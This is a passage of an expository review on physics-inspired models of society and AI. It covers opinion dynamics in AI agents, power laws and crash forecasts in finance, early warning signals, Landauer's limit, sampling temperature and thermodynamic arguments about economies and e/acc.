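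Itkin offers a rule for when a mean-field model, which represents a group by its average, is good enough. If all agents see the same information, such as one list of trending posts, the model's error shrinks as the group grows. If each community has its own feed, its members share the same distortions, and adding more members does not reduce the error. A million agents in five communities may then be about as hard to summarize as five independent agents. On a social network, whether a mean-field model works therefore depends largely on the recommendation system, which its owner can change quickly.

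Memory makes agents less like the atoms in a magnet. When Itkin gave DeepSeek agents a history of past conversations, those conversations together influenced the agents' next opinion about half as much as the current conversation did. Fukushima found that adding a single line telling an agent its current answer made the odds of it repeating that answer nearly seven times as high. De Marzo and colleagues' agents were given no such line, which probably made them easier for a majority to sway.

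None of these experiments gave agents tools. An agent that can run a calculation or look up a source has a reason to disagree with the majority, and the bias h may change during a discussion as the agent finds new evidence. The agents in De Marzo and colleagues' 2026 study also reasoned little or not at all before answering, whereas deployed agents often reason at length. More reasoning could make an agent more independent or better at working out what the majority wants, and measurements are needed to tell which.

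Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is the obvious place to look for such behaviour outside the laboratory. De Marzo and colleagues cite two early studies which found that its agents form complex structures and statistical patterns typical of human social networks. Many different processes can produce these patterns, so they are not evidence for the two-opinion equation. Researchers also cannot tell from the posts alone what an agent read before it wrote, or what its owner had told it to do. Two agents may agree because one persuaded the other, or because both run on the same language model.

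El and colleagues suggest applying their analysis to Moltbook, and an archive of its posts is public. A convincing test would need a record of what each agent saw. An even better test would also randomly vary how many supporting votes an agent sees beside a post. Researchers could then measure β directly and check whether it predicts how opinion changes in parts of the site outside the experiment.

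### Agents as stand-ins for people

Many researchers hope to learn about human societies by simulating them with AI agents, which are cheaper than volunteers and can take part in experiments that would be impossible or unethical with people. The social scientists Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg reviewed such simulations in 2025 and found that validation was poor. Many studies checked only whether the agents' behaviour seemed believable.

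A simulation can also match real data for trivial reasons. In EconAgent, a simulated economy, language models play households that decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. The simulation reproduced Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall when unemployment rises, with a reported correlation of −0.92. When Itkin rebuilt the economy and replaced the language models with households that tossed a coin to decide whether to work, the correlation was −1.00. Output in the simulation depends almost entirely on how many households work, so Okun's law would appear however they decided.

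EconAgent also reproduced the Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation to be lower when unemployment is higher. This result does depend on how the households behave, but it is also sensitive to the prompt. With simulated households based on DeepSeek's answers, the correlation was −0.73 if the model reasoned before answering and −0.43 if it did not. When the prompt described inflation in more dramatic language and the model did not reason, the correlation disappeared. A researcher who tried only one of these prompts could easily have mistaken the result for a finding about people.

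The same caution applies to conformity. AI agents in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments changed their opinions on abortion or immigration after reading a list of strangers' names, while answers to many questions in the European Social Survey barely changed over two decades. People remember their earlier opinions and often have reasons for them. To test whether agents are a good model of people, researchers could show both the same splits on the same questions, compare the agents' β and h with people's, and then check whether the agents' values predict where groups of people end up. El and colleagues did not make that comparison, and they call any resemblance between their agents and human opinion "a hypothesis for future work".

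## What financial markets show about power laws and warning signs

Physicists have better data on financial markets than on almost any other part of society. Exchanges record every order and price, whereas the European Social Survey is conducted about every two years. Since the 1990s, econophysicists have searched market records for statistical patterns like those in physical systems near a critical point, and some have tried to forecast crashes. Later evidence has supported the patterns much more than the forecasts.

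### Price changes and large orders

Standard models of finance long assumed that price changes follow a bell curve. *Market Crashes as Critical Phenomena?* (Jhun, Palacios and Weatherall, 2017) quotes an estimate by Mandelbrot and Hudson that, under this assumption, the fall in US share prices on 31 August 1998 had odds of one in 20 million. There were three such falls that month, which had odds of about one in 500 billion.

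The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot argued in 1963 that extreme changes are a normal feature of markets. In *Econophysics* (2022), Bouchaud plots daily changes from 2011 to 2013 in three kinds of price: US shares, the cost of insuring the same companies' debt, and the volatility implied by options on the shares. After he rescales each by its own volatility, all three probability densities have a similar power-law tail, with an exponent of about 3.5. The probability of a change larger than x therefore falls as x^(−2.5), so doubling the size of a change makes it 5.7 times rarer. Under a bell curve, doubling it from five to ten standard deviations makes it more than 10¹⁶ times rarer.

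Large price changes also tend to follow large ones, in either direction. Mandelbrot got some details wrong. He proposed a family of curves called Lévy-stable distributions, which predict even more extreme changes than markets have, as Bouchaud (2026) notes in *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"*.

The other main regularity concerns large orders. An investment fund that wants to buy many shares usually splits the order into small ones, and its buying pushes up the price. The square-root law relates the average rise to the size of the whole order:

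price change / daily volatility = c·√(order size / daily trading volume).

Suppose a share's daily volatility is 2% and c is 0.84, the average in Tokyo. An order for 1% of the day's volume then raises the price by about 0.17%, and an order four times as large raises it by 0.34%.

Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested the law on every account trading on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They estimated an exponent for each stock, covering 942 stocks before a 2015 system upgrade and 1,357 after it. The average was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. They then simulated prices that obey an exact square-root law, and got the same average and a standard deviation of 0.062. Nearly all the variation between stocks could be chance, though real differences of about 0.03 are also possible. The average exponent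 for 1,293 individual traders was 0.493.

Two rival models predicted that the exponent would differ between stocks, depending on how the sizes of large orders are distributed. Sato and Kanazawa found no such relationship. This is unusually good evidence for a universal exponent in social data, although the data come from one exchange and the researchers had to infer which small orders were parts of the same large order.

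A simple possible explanation for the law is that the number of shares on offer at each price increases in proportion to the distance from the current price. To raise the price by x, a buyer would then have to buy everything on offer up to that point, a quantity proportional to x², so the price change is proportional to the square root of the quantity bought. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) also attributes the law to the mechanics of trading. In data from Tokyo, the effect of each small order is proportional to the square root of its size, and then fades as the inverse square root of time.

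So the exponent can be the same for every stock without being a critical exponent. The law holds on ordinary trading days, and the explanation based on waiting orders does not require the market to be near a transition.

### Ordinary causes of power laws

Physicists have good reason to associate power laws with critical points. Suppose each sale of a share triggers R further sales on average. If R is below 1, the sizes of these cascades follow a power law with an exponent of 3/2, but only up to about 1/(1 − R)² sales. The power law ends at around 100 sales when R = 0.9 and at around 10,000 when R = 0.99. It continues without limit only at the critical point, R = 1.

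R is unlikely to equal 1 by chance, but a theory called self-organized criticality proposes that some systems move towards their critical point by themselves. Bouchaud gives the example of firms that hold spare stock in case a supplier fails. Stock is expensive, so while crises are rare, competition leads firms to hold less of it, until a small shortage can spread through the whole economy.

But a power law can also arise when nobody influences anyone else. Suppose new companies are founded at a steady rate and, without affecting one another, each grows by 10% a year and has a 10% chance of closing in any year. About one in ten surviving companies will be old enough to have reached at least ten times its starting size, and about one in a hundred will have reached at least a hundred times. This is a power law, and it matches the pattern Robert Axtell found in 2001 in the sizes of US firms.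 Its exponent depends only on the ratio of the closure rate to the growth rate.

Mixing calm and turbulent periods also produces heavy tails. Suppose price changes follow a bell curve every day, with a standard deviation of 0.8% on nine days out of ten and 2% on the tenth. The overall standard deviation is about 1%. A single bell curve with that standard deviation would produce a change of more than 5% about once in 9,000 years of trading, but the mixture produces one about every three years. With only two levels of volatility, the tail is not an exact power law, but it can be one if volatility varies continuously over a wide range.

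Bouchaud lists three explanations for a power law: a nearby critical point, growth in proportion to size, and the combination of many different processes. He considers it debatable whether markets are literally self-organized critical systems.

Estimating R directly is more informative than looking at the shape of a tail. Bouchaud reports estimates close to 1 for financial markets, and about 0.9 for price rises that lead other firms to raise their own prices. But Vladimir Filimonov and Didier Sornette showed in 2015 that the standard method can give a value near 1 for a market that is not close to critical if the background rate of trading changes during the period studied. For example, if news makes everyone trade more at noon, trades at 12:01 may look like responses to trades at 12:00.

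### How to test for a power law

A power law appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Researchers have looked for such lines to identify power laws since Vilfredo Pareto studied the distribution of wealth in the late nineteenth century. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, showed that this method is unreliable. They drew 100 numbers from each of three distributions (a power law, a log-normal and an exponential), and all three samples looked roughly straight. Even when data follow a power law, fitting a line can give the wrong exponent. For 10,000 numbers drawn from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, a line fitted to an ordinary histogram gave 1.39.

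Their own test has three steps.

1. Estimate where the power law starts and its exponent. For n values x₁, x₂, … above a starting point x_min, the estimate is α = 1 + n/[ln(x₁/x_min) + ln(x₂/x_min) + …]. The best starting point is the one that gives the smallest gap between the fitted curve and the data. On the same 10,000 numbers, this formula gave an exponent of 2.50.
2. Generate a few thousand artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fit each one in the same way, and count how many fit worse than the real data. If 10% or fewer do, reject the power law.
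3. Compare the power law with alternatives, such as a log-normal distribution, to see whether one fits clearly better.

"Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data" tested 24 data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws, and rejected a power law for seven of them. These included the wealth of the 400 richest Americans in 2003, although wealth is the classic example of a power law. The best fit covered the 302 people with more than about $900 million, but almost none of the artificial data sets generated from that fit matched it as badly as the real data did. The other standard curves fitted even worse. The paper also rejected a power law for links to websites and for earthquakes in California, which are often cited as an example of self-organized criticality.

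The other 17 data sets passed the second step, but only the word frequencies in *Moby Dick* were convincing after the third. Log-normal distributions were especially hard to rule out. With a very large sample, the test can reject a power law because of deviations too small to matter, so a rejected power law may still be a useful approximation.

The smooth curves that AI developers call scaling laws are also power laws, but they relate two quantities instead of describing how common different sizes are. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that a language model's loss, its error in predicting text, is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.076. A model ten times larger therefore has about 16% less loss, whether it grows from one million parameters to ten million or from 100 million to a billion.

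The proportional improvement is the same at every size, so the curve gives no reason to expect a transition at any particular size. Transitions are still possible, since many small jumps can add up to a smooth power law, as in Nguyen and Barbier's model. The straight line is also approximate. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula in which loss cannot fall below 1.69, which makes the line bend as models improve.

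### The quarrel over econophysics

In *Worrying trends in econophysics* (2006), Gallegati, Keen and colleagues, who were allies of the field, praised its work on financial data and the growth of firms but made four complaints. They wrote that econophysicists did not know what economists had already done, resisted rigorous statistics, expected to find universal regularities in too many places, and borrowed models in which people exchange money as molecules exchange energy, so that the total amount of money never changes.

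In *Response to "Worrying Trends in Econophysics"*, the physicist Joseph McCauley accepted part of this criticism. He agreed that money is not conserved, since banks create it through credit, but said that most leading research groups did not assume that it was. He also agreed that physicists expected universality without good reason. He put the tail exponents of financial markets at about 2 to 7, depending on the market. This range matters for managing risk because a change twice as large is half as likely with an exponent of 2, but 64 times less likely with an exponent of 7. Bouchaud's single curve for three kinds of price is therefore not evidence that every market has the same tail.

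McCauley rejected the other two complaints. He thought economics textbooks would mostly teach physicists to repeat economists' mistakes, and that the textbooks' lessons should be tested or abandoned. He also accused economists of choosing a model in advance and forcing it to fit data from markets that keep changing. His group instead derived its model from the data. This may avoid the error of forcing a fit, but the model still needs to be tested against rivals, and McCauley himself warned that many different models can fit the same price data.

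Cosma Shalizi, a former physicist and one of the three developers of the power-law test, thought all four complaints were fair. In *Why Oh Why Can't We Have Better Econophysics?* (2007), he blames physicists' training. They learn about universality from phase transitions, where a very crude model can give exactly the right exponents, and conclude that details do not matter elsewhere either. His example is the minority game, in which players try to choose the less popular of two options. Physicists published a huge number of papers on a version whose players follow look-up tables, although experiments had shown that people do not choose that way and nobody had proved that the difference was irrelevant.

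In *Ten years after "Worrying trends in econophysics"*, Paul Ormerod (2016), one of the four critics, credits the field with important additions to knowledge but says that physicists' weak statistics and neglect of economics still put economists off. Bouchaud, who works in the field, is about as critical. He thinks it has produced too many very bad papers and perhaps not many very good ones, and has had very little effect on mainstream economics. He also blames economists for insisting for years that people are perfectly rational and markets are efficient.

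### A crash as a critical point

*Crashes as Critical Points* (Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette, 2000) uses the physics of phase transitions to model market crashes. In the model, traders imitate their closest contacts but also act on private impulses. Usually the impulses dominate, and sales roughly balance purchases. If imitation becomes strong enough, a large share of traders can decide to sell at once, even without an organizer or important news.

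The second step describes the risk of a crash. Let h(t) be the probability per unit of time that a crash happens at time t, if it has not happened yet. Johansen and colleagues assume that imitation makes this risk increase faster as it gets larger:

dh/dt = C·h^δ, with δ greater than 2.

The risk then becomes infinite at a specific critical time, t_c. With δ = 3, for example, the risk is proportional to 1/√(t_c − t), so it doubles whenever the remaining time falls to a quarter of its previous value.

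The third step derives the price's growth rate from the crash risk. Rational investors will hold a share that might crash only if its price rises fast enough to make up for the risk. If a crash would cut the price by a fraction k, the price must grow at a rate of k times the crash risk h(t), so it rises faster as a crash becomes more likely. For example, if a crash would cut the price by 25%, the price must rise by 0.5% a month when the risk is 2% a month, and by 2% a month when the risk reaches 8%.

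The last step adds oscillations. In some networks, a few traders influence many others, and the same pattern repeats at larger scales. The exponent of the risk can then be a complex number, which adds a wave that depends on the logarithm of the remaining time. Adding up the growth gives a formula for the price before the crash:

ln p(t) = ln p_c − (t_c − t)^β·{A + B·cos[ω·ln(t_c − t) + φ]}.

Here p_c is the price at the critical time, β sets how sharply the price accelerates, and ω sets how quickly the waves shorten. A, B and φ set the size and position of the curve and its waves.

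For the US stock market before the crash of October 1987, the best fit has β = 0.33 and ω = 7.4. This value of ω makes each wave about 2.3 times shorter than the one before it. If one peak comes 24 months before the critical time, the next three come about 10, 4 and 2 months before it. The fitted critical time is in late September 1987, about three weeks before the crash.

This is less impressive than it looks because the formula has seven adjustable numbers and the data contain only a few waves. Prices that wander at random also form waves, and some will fit the formula by chance. *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* avoids part of this problem by analysing changes in the price instead of its level. The waves were not statistically significant in data from 1980 to 1986, which leave out the last months before the crash. Leaving out those months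 makes a real pattern harder to detect, but a useful warning sign has to be visible before the event.

In the model, the critical time is only the most likely time for a crash. A crash can come earlier, or the bubble may end without one. That is reasonable for a theory of risk, but it means no single outcome can refute the model. Laloux and Potters, in *Reply to Johansen's comment*, point to a crash in 1997 that came before the predicted date, and to Japanese government bonds in 1995, which declined smoothly instead of crashing. They doubt that one mechanism could produce such different endings and still give the same warning.

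### What kind of explanation the model offers

If crashes belonged to one universality class, they would have the same exponents. *Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance* reports that the ratio between successive waves is roughly the same across the crashes it covers. But Jhun and colleagues point out that the exponent β differs considerably between the 1929 and 1987 crashes, and that a study of 88 years of the Dow Jones index found no typical value for it. They conclude that crashes do not form a universality class in the physicists' sense.

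Jhun and colleagues still think the model can explain crashes, though not in the way that renormalization explains critical exponents. It explains that a particular market can crash without major news because its traders have become linked in a way that lets a small disturbance spread to everyone. They call this explanation causal, in the sense that changing the links between traders would change the probability of a crash. A regulator might therefore prevent a crash by disrupting those links. So a minimal model can identify a cause even though it leaves out most details.

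Fitting the price alone cannot test whether the model has identified the real cause of crashes. Researchers would have to measure who imitates whom before a crash and show that changing those links changes the risk. Jhun and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the evidence for the model is good. They also acknowledge that its builders chose the formula for the risk by analogy with a magnet's susceptibility and did not derive it from a network of traders.

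### Forecasts made in advance

Sornette and his colleagues have published several forecasts in advance, which is a much fairer test than fitting past crashes. In January 1999 Johansen and Sornette used a related formula to predict that Japan's Nikkei index would recover to about 20,500 by the end of the year. It rose by 37%, to 18,934, although many observers had expected little improvement. In 2002 Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou predicted that US shares would fall severely after early 2003 and keep falling until the first half of 2004, but shares rose by 26% in 2003.

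Two forecasts are little evidence about a method, and researchers can easily publicize their successes and leave out their failures. Sornette's group designed *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2009) to prevent this selective reporting. They kept their forecasts secret but published a digital fingerprint of each document, a code that would change if anyone edited the text. When they later released the documents, anyone could check that the forecasts were the original ones. They also promised to report every failure. The group hypothesized that bubbles can be diagnosed before they end and that their end dates can be predicted better than by chance.

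The first release contained three forecasts, and a fourth followed in December 2009. The second volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010) covered seven bubbles, with likely end dates for four of them. The third volume (2010) covered 27, with dates for 25.

Even if the group publishes every forecast, counting hits is not enough to show that it can predict crashes, because volatile prices often fall anyway. Suppose a randomly chosen asset has a 30% chance of falling far enough within the predicted dates to count as the end of a bubble. Chance alone would produce seven or eight hits in 25 forecasts, and the group would need at least 12 to pass the usual test of significance. It would need still more if the assets tend to fall together, since one bad month could turn many forecasts into hits. A full test would also count crashes in assets that the group had not listed as bubbles.

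### When slower recovery gives a warning

Other researchers look for warnings that do not depend on a particular formula for the price. The most common is critical slowing down, the slower recovery near a threshold that also occurs in the two-opinion group. Bouchaud explains it with a quantity x that is pulled back towards its normal level while random shocks disturb it:

dx/dt = −κx + random shocks.

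The strength of the pull is κ. A disturbance shrinks to about a third of its size after a time 1/κ, and the variance of x is σ²/(2κ), where σ is the size of the shocks. If κ falls to a tenth of its value, recovery takes ten times as long and the typical swing becomes about three times as large. Successive measurements also become more alike, so their autocorrelation rises. Researchers can therefore look for rising variance and autocorrelation without knowing the system's equations.

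The warning can come late, as in the two-opinion group. If β is 1.5 and the members' bias towards A slowly grows, a majority for B persists until the bias reaches 0.138, then collapses.

| Bias towards A | B's lead | Recovery time in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 1.7 |
| 0.10 | 0.75 | 2.9 |
| 0.13 | 0.67 | 5.9 |
| 0.138 | 0.60 | about 28 |

A system can be more than two-thirds of the way to the threshold and still recover in less than twice the time it took at the start. Most of the slowing happens just before the collapse, when there may be little time left to act.

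The method has worked in experiments where researchers moved a system towards a known threshold. Lei Dai and colleagues did this with yeast in 2012. Yeast cells share the sugar they break down, so a population that becomes too sparse cannot feed itself. As they diluted the populations more heavily, the fluctuations became larger and slower before the populations collapsed. In 2011 Stephen Carpenter and colleagues reported a similar result from a whole lake, to which they had gradually added predatory fish. They used a neighbouring lake as a comparison, and found warning signs in the altered lake more than a year before its food web finished changing.

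A 2016 study by Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues found that prices became more variable before major US stock market crashes but did not recover more slowly from shocks. Larger shocks alone could have caused the extra variability, because variance rises with shock size σ even if the recovery rate κ stays the same. Slow recovery is also probably hard to find in prices, because traders who saw a price drifting predictably back to its normal level could profit by trading at once, and their trades would remove the drift.

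Some transitions give no such warning. In the two-opinion group with a bias of 0.10, a campaign that suddenly raises A's share from one-eighth to more than a third will tip the group, even though its recovery time was only 2.9 rounds beforehand. The group can also tip without warning if the bias jumps straight from 0 to 0.20, because the group spends no time near the threshold. Slowing down can also be a false alarm, since it occurs before continuous transitions that involve no collapse.

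Studying only systems that collapsed makes warning signs seem more reliable than they are. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed this in 2012 with simulated populations whose conditions never changed. A few collapsed because of a run of bad luck. Many of those showed rising variance or autocorrelation beforehand, even though none had been approaching a threshold, because a long run of bad luck that ends in collapse resembles slow recovery from a disturbance.

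False alarms are also common when crashes are rare. Suppose 20 markets out of 1,000 crash in a year, and a warning sign appears in 80% of those that crash and 20% of those that do not. The sign would correctly flag 16 markets and wrongly flag 196, so fewer than one warning in 13 would be right. Researchers who studied only the 20 crashes would conclude that the sign works 80% of the time.

To predict a social change caused by AI with these methods, a researcher would first need a quantity that returns to a normal level after a disturbance, such as the share of a company's work that employees do without AI. A steadily rising adoption curve has no such level. Detecting a rise in autocorrelation from 0.6 to 0.8 with reasonable confidence then takes about 100 measurements before the rise and 100 after it, or almost 17 years of monthly data. Weekly data would help less than one might expect, because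 each week's measurement would add little new information.

Researchers would also have to measure the shocks separately. If companies release new AI models more often, or each release changes more, the variance will rise even if society is not near a threshold. Researchers know when short service outages start and end, so they could use them to measure how long different companies take to return to their usual way of working. The comparison would have to include industries where no abrupt change followed. In a group of AI agents, researchers can switch a few agents to the minority opinion, time the group's recovery, and repeat this at different levels of bias to see whether recovery slows before the majority collapses.

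## Energy, entropy and temperature applied to economies and AI

Some writers describe economies and AI with ideas from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work, in which energy, entropy and temperature have precise meanings. Energy is conserved, which means its total never changes. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are consistent with what an observer sees. Temperature can be measured with a thermometer. When someone speaks of the temperature of a language model or the entropy of an economy, it helps to ask what stays constant, what they are counting and how they would measure the quantity.

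### The heat that computers give off

Computers are a literal case, since nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that some of this heat is unavoidable. A memory cell holds a 0 or a 1, and erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states become one, which lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much, in the form of heat:

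E = kT ln 2.

At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

Current AI chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit. According to NVIDIA, a data centre that draws 100 megawatts can run 40,000 of its Rubin chips, which together perform 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second on 4-bit numbers. Each operation therefore takes about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, about 25 million times the limit for one bit. But an operation involves more than one bit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that a 4-bit operation switches at least 30 transistors. If each switch erased one bit, the chips would still use about 800,000 times the minimum.

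Much of the energy goes into moving data. Sending one bit across a chip takes about 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules, four times as much as a whole calculation with 16-bit numbers. Transistors also need a margin of energy to hold a bit reliably. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains that only an infinitely slow computation could reach the limit, so even a perfect chip would use more energy than that.

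Ho and colleagues put the practical ceiling for conventional chips at about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, though this estimate could easily be off by a factor of five. That is about 340 times NVIDIA's figure, but each operation would still use about 74,000 times the energy of Landauer's limit for erasing one bit. Designers will therefore hit other obstacles long before Landauer's limit. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle go below the limit, but they would need a very different design.

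Landauer's limit is sound physics, but it barely constrains AI today. We also can't use it to predict AI's total energy use, which depends on demand. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that generating one token (a word or part of a word) takes around 2 joules. It argues that when tokens became cheaper, people found so many new uses for them that total energy consumption rose.

### A temperature without heat

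The "temperature" of a language model is a different matter. The model gives every possible next word a score, z, and a program converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of word i = e^(zᵢ/T) / (sum of e^(zⱼ/T) over all words j).

Ludwig Boltzmann's nineteenth-century formula for the probability that a physical system is in a particular state has the same form, with −E/k in place of z, where E is the state's energy.

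Suppose a model is completing "The cat sat on the" and has only two candidates, "mat", with a score of 2.1, and "roof", with a score of 1.0. At T = 1, it chooses "mat" 75% of the time. At T = 0.5 this rises to 90%, and at T = 2 it falls to 63%. The probability of "mat" approaches 100% as T approaches zero, and 50% as T becomes very large.

A language model's temperature, T, is a number that the user sets, and raising it does not make the chip hotter. The model's scores for possible next words are not energy either, since words do not exchange them while keeping the total fixed. The "critical temperature" that researchers have reported for groups of AI agents is also a setting in an equation rather than a physical temperature.

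The resemblance to Boltzmann's formula also does not hold for whole texts, because the program applies the formula to one word at a time. Suppose a model starts a reply with "Yes" 40% of the time and then stops, and starts with "No" 60% of the time and then adds one of ten equally likely reasons. The most likely complete reply is "Yes", at 40%, since each of the others has a probability of 6%. A physical system with these probabilities at T = 1 would settle on "Yes" as it cooled. As the language model's temperature is lowered, it instead settles on "No", the more likely first word, and so produces one of the 6% replies.

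In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) defined the energy of a text so that less probable texts have more of it. In a small model, they found that the average energy rose as they lowered the temperature over part of the range. In a physical system that obeys Boltzmann's formula, average energy cannot rise as temperature falls.

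### Does text have a phase transition?

A number can be a control parameter even if it isn't a physical temperature. Language models, for example, tend to repeat themselves at low sampling temperatures and write gibberish at high ones, and several research groups have looked for a phase transition in between.

The best evidence comes from Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima's *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024), because they varied the length of the text. They generated text with a 160-million-parameter model, labelled each word with its part of speech, and measured how the correlation between proper nouns changed with the distance between them. At temperature T = 0.4, the correlation levelled off above zero as the distance grew. At T = 1.6 it fell quickly to zero, and near T = 1 it fell as a power law. The total correlation per word kept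 growing with the length of the text below T ≈ 1, but stopped growing above it. Varying the length of the text is the same test as varying group size, described earlier, with words in place of people. Larger models gave similar results.

Nakaishi and colleagues also argue that human language is near a critical point, because correlations in human writing follow a power law too and their model's text was most like human text near the model's transition. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, give a reason for caution. They invented a language in which every text grows from one symbol by repeated branching, much as a book divides into chapters, paragraphs and sentences. They could calculate the exact probability of each next symbol without training a network. The correlations followed a power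 law at every temperature they tested, with no sign of a transition.

The branching explains the power law. Suppose the correlation between two symbols shrinks to 80% of its previous value with every step along the branches that connect them. Doubling their distance in the text adds about two steps, so each doubling cuts the correlation to 64% of its previous value, which is a power law. Human language could have power laws for the same reason without being near a critical point. This does not refute the transition in trained models, because the evidence for it also includes the effect of text length.

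Other studies have found abrupt changes at other temperatures. *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (2025) places the change between 0.7 and 1 for several models. For *(Un)biased data and spin glasses reveal clustering for Turing phase transitions* (2025), George, Yusaf and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o imitate the flirtatious rhymed emails Dartmouth College students send one another. The wording changed sharply between 1.25 and 1.38. The share of readers who could tell the AI's email from a student's rose from 41% at 1.25 to 91% at 1.75. The researchers did not vary the length of the emails, so the change may be steep without being a phase transition.

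Arnold and colleagues found two rapid changes in their small model, at temperatures of about 0.02 and 0.5. They think the upper one is better described as a crossover, a change that is fast but smooth. The upper change also appeared in a program that chose words only by how common they are. Words in that program have no effect on one another, so the change cannot be collective.

### Money that behaves like energy

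In 2000 the physicists Adrian Drăgulescu and Victor Yakovenko designed a model economy in which the total amount of money is conserved. Two randomly chosen people meet and one pays the other a small sum, unless the payer can't afford it. Nobody produces anything or creates new money.

Three people can divide three coins among themselves in ten ways. If they always pay each other one coin at a time, all ten are equally likely in the long run, because every payment is exactly as likely as the payment that would reverse it. Any one person has no coins in four of the ten, one coin in three, two coins in two and all three in one. Having few coins is therefore more common than having many, although everyone follows the same rule.

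Now take 1,000 people with an average of 100 coins each. Every extra coin that one person holds leaves fewer for the others, which reduces the number of ways to divide the rest by about 1%. The probability therefore falls by the same proportion with each coin, which is an exponential distribution:

probability of having more than m = e^(−m/T).

Here T is the average amount of money per person, which corresponds to temperature in a gas. About 37% of people have more than the average, and 5% have more than three times the average. Chance alone leaves the poorer half with only 15% of the money.

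Yakovenko and A. Christian Silva later compared this curve with US tax data for 1983 to 2001. It fitted the incomes of about 97 to 99% of the population, while the highest incomes followed a power law. This close fit is weak evidence for the model. Income is a flow, not a fixed stock that people pass around, and an exponential distribution also appears if each person's income moves up and down by random amounts, with a slight downward drift and a floor at zero. Silva and Yakovenko used an explanation of this kind, which does not require anything to be conserved.

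The main objection, which critics of econophysics have often raised, is that economies produce wealth. When a baker sells a loaf for €3, both the baker and the customer are usually better off, but the model records only that €3 changed hands. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko reply that they are modelling money, not wealth, and that an ordinary purchase doesn't create or destroy money. They are right about purchases, but bank lending does create money, as McCauley acknowledged. The model is most useful as a null model, because it shows how much inequality could arise from luck alone.

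### Utility as energy and the economy as a furnace

In *More Heat than Light* (1989), the historian Philip Mirowski argued that William Stanley Jevons, Léon Walras and other founders of modern price theory modelled utility, the satisfaction that people get from goods, on energy. Irving Fisher made the analogy explicit in 1892 with a table in which a person corresponds to a particle, marginal utility to force and utility to energy.

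Mirowski thought neoclassical economists had copied equations from physics but ignored the conservation law behind them. A ball rolling downhill loses potential energy and gains the same amount of energy of motion. If utility is the potential energy, the equations imply that utility plus spending should stay constant, which makes little economic sense.

This is a good objection to the analogy, but it does not show that the theory of demand is wrong. Economists can derive that theory without mentioning energy, by assuming that people rank their options consistently, much as Goodwin could derive his equations without mentioning predators. They can then test the assumption without relying on the analogy. For example, in the standard theory the value of a basket of goods does not depend on how someone came to own it, just as the potential energy of a ball on a hill does not depend on how it got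 there. Experiments have found that people often demand more money to give up a mug they have just received than others will pay for the same mug, which counts against the theory.

Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, a Romanian-born economist, used entropy more literally. In *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971), he criticized textbooks for depicting the economy as a circle in which money and goods flow forever. A real economy turns coal and ores into waste heat and scattered matter, and the same lump of coal can't be burned twice, however high the price of coal.

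Georgescu-Roegen was right that the same coal can't be burned twice, but what this means for growth is disputed. Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz studied models in which machines and knowledge can replace more and more of the natural resources an economy uses. Georgescu-Roegen objected that machines are themselves made of resources. He also claimed that complete recycling is impossible even with unlimited energy. Many critics think this goes beyond the second law of thermodynamics, which allows scattered matter to be collected again with enough energy. The Earth receives several thousand times as much energy from the Sun as people use.

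The second law therefore sets an outer limit on the economy, much as Landauer's limit does for computers, but technology and costs determine when shortages begin to matter. Entropy also doesn't measure economic value, as Georgescu-Roegen himself acknowledged. His example was poisonous mushrooms, which have low entropy but are no use as food.

### Does thermodynamics favour intelligence?

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants AI and other technologies to advance as fast as possible. One of its founding texts is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which the physicist Guillaume Verdon, under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, published with bayeslord in July 2022.

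Their argument starts from "dissipative adaptation", physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter receiving energy from outside, such as sunlight, can rearrange itself to absorb more of that energy and give it off as heat. They infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter does more of this. In their view, life does it by reproducing, intelligence by finding new resources, and capitalism by directing resources to where they are useful. They conclude that thermodynamics favours larger and smarter civilizations, and that people should follow the "will of the universe" by helping this process and not over-regulating new technology.

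England's own result is much narrower. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, begin with a relation that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. A process that releases an amount of heat Q is e^(Q/kT) times as likely as the exact reverse of that process. If Q is 10kT, the process is about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as backwards. But people who want to predict the future need to compare one outcome with a different outcome. For two outcomes, 1 and 2, that could follow from the same starting point, the paper derives

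ln(P₁/P₂) = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ.

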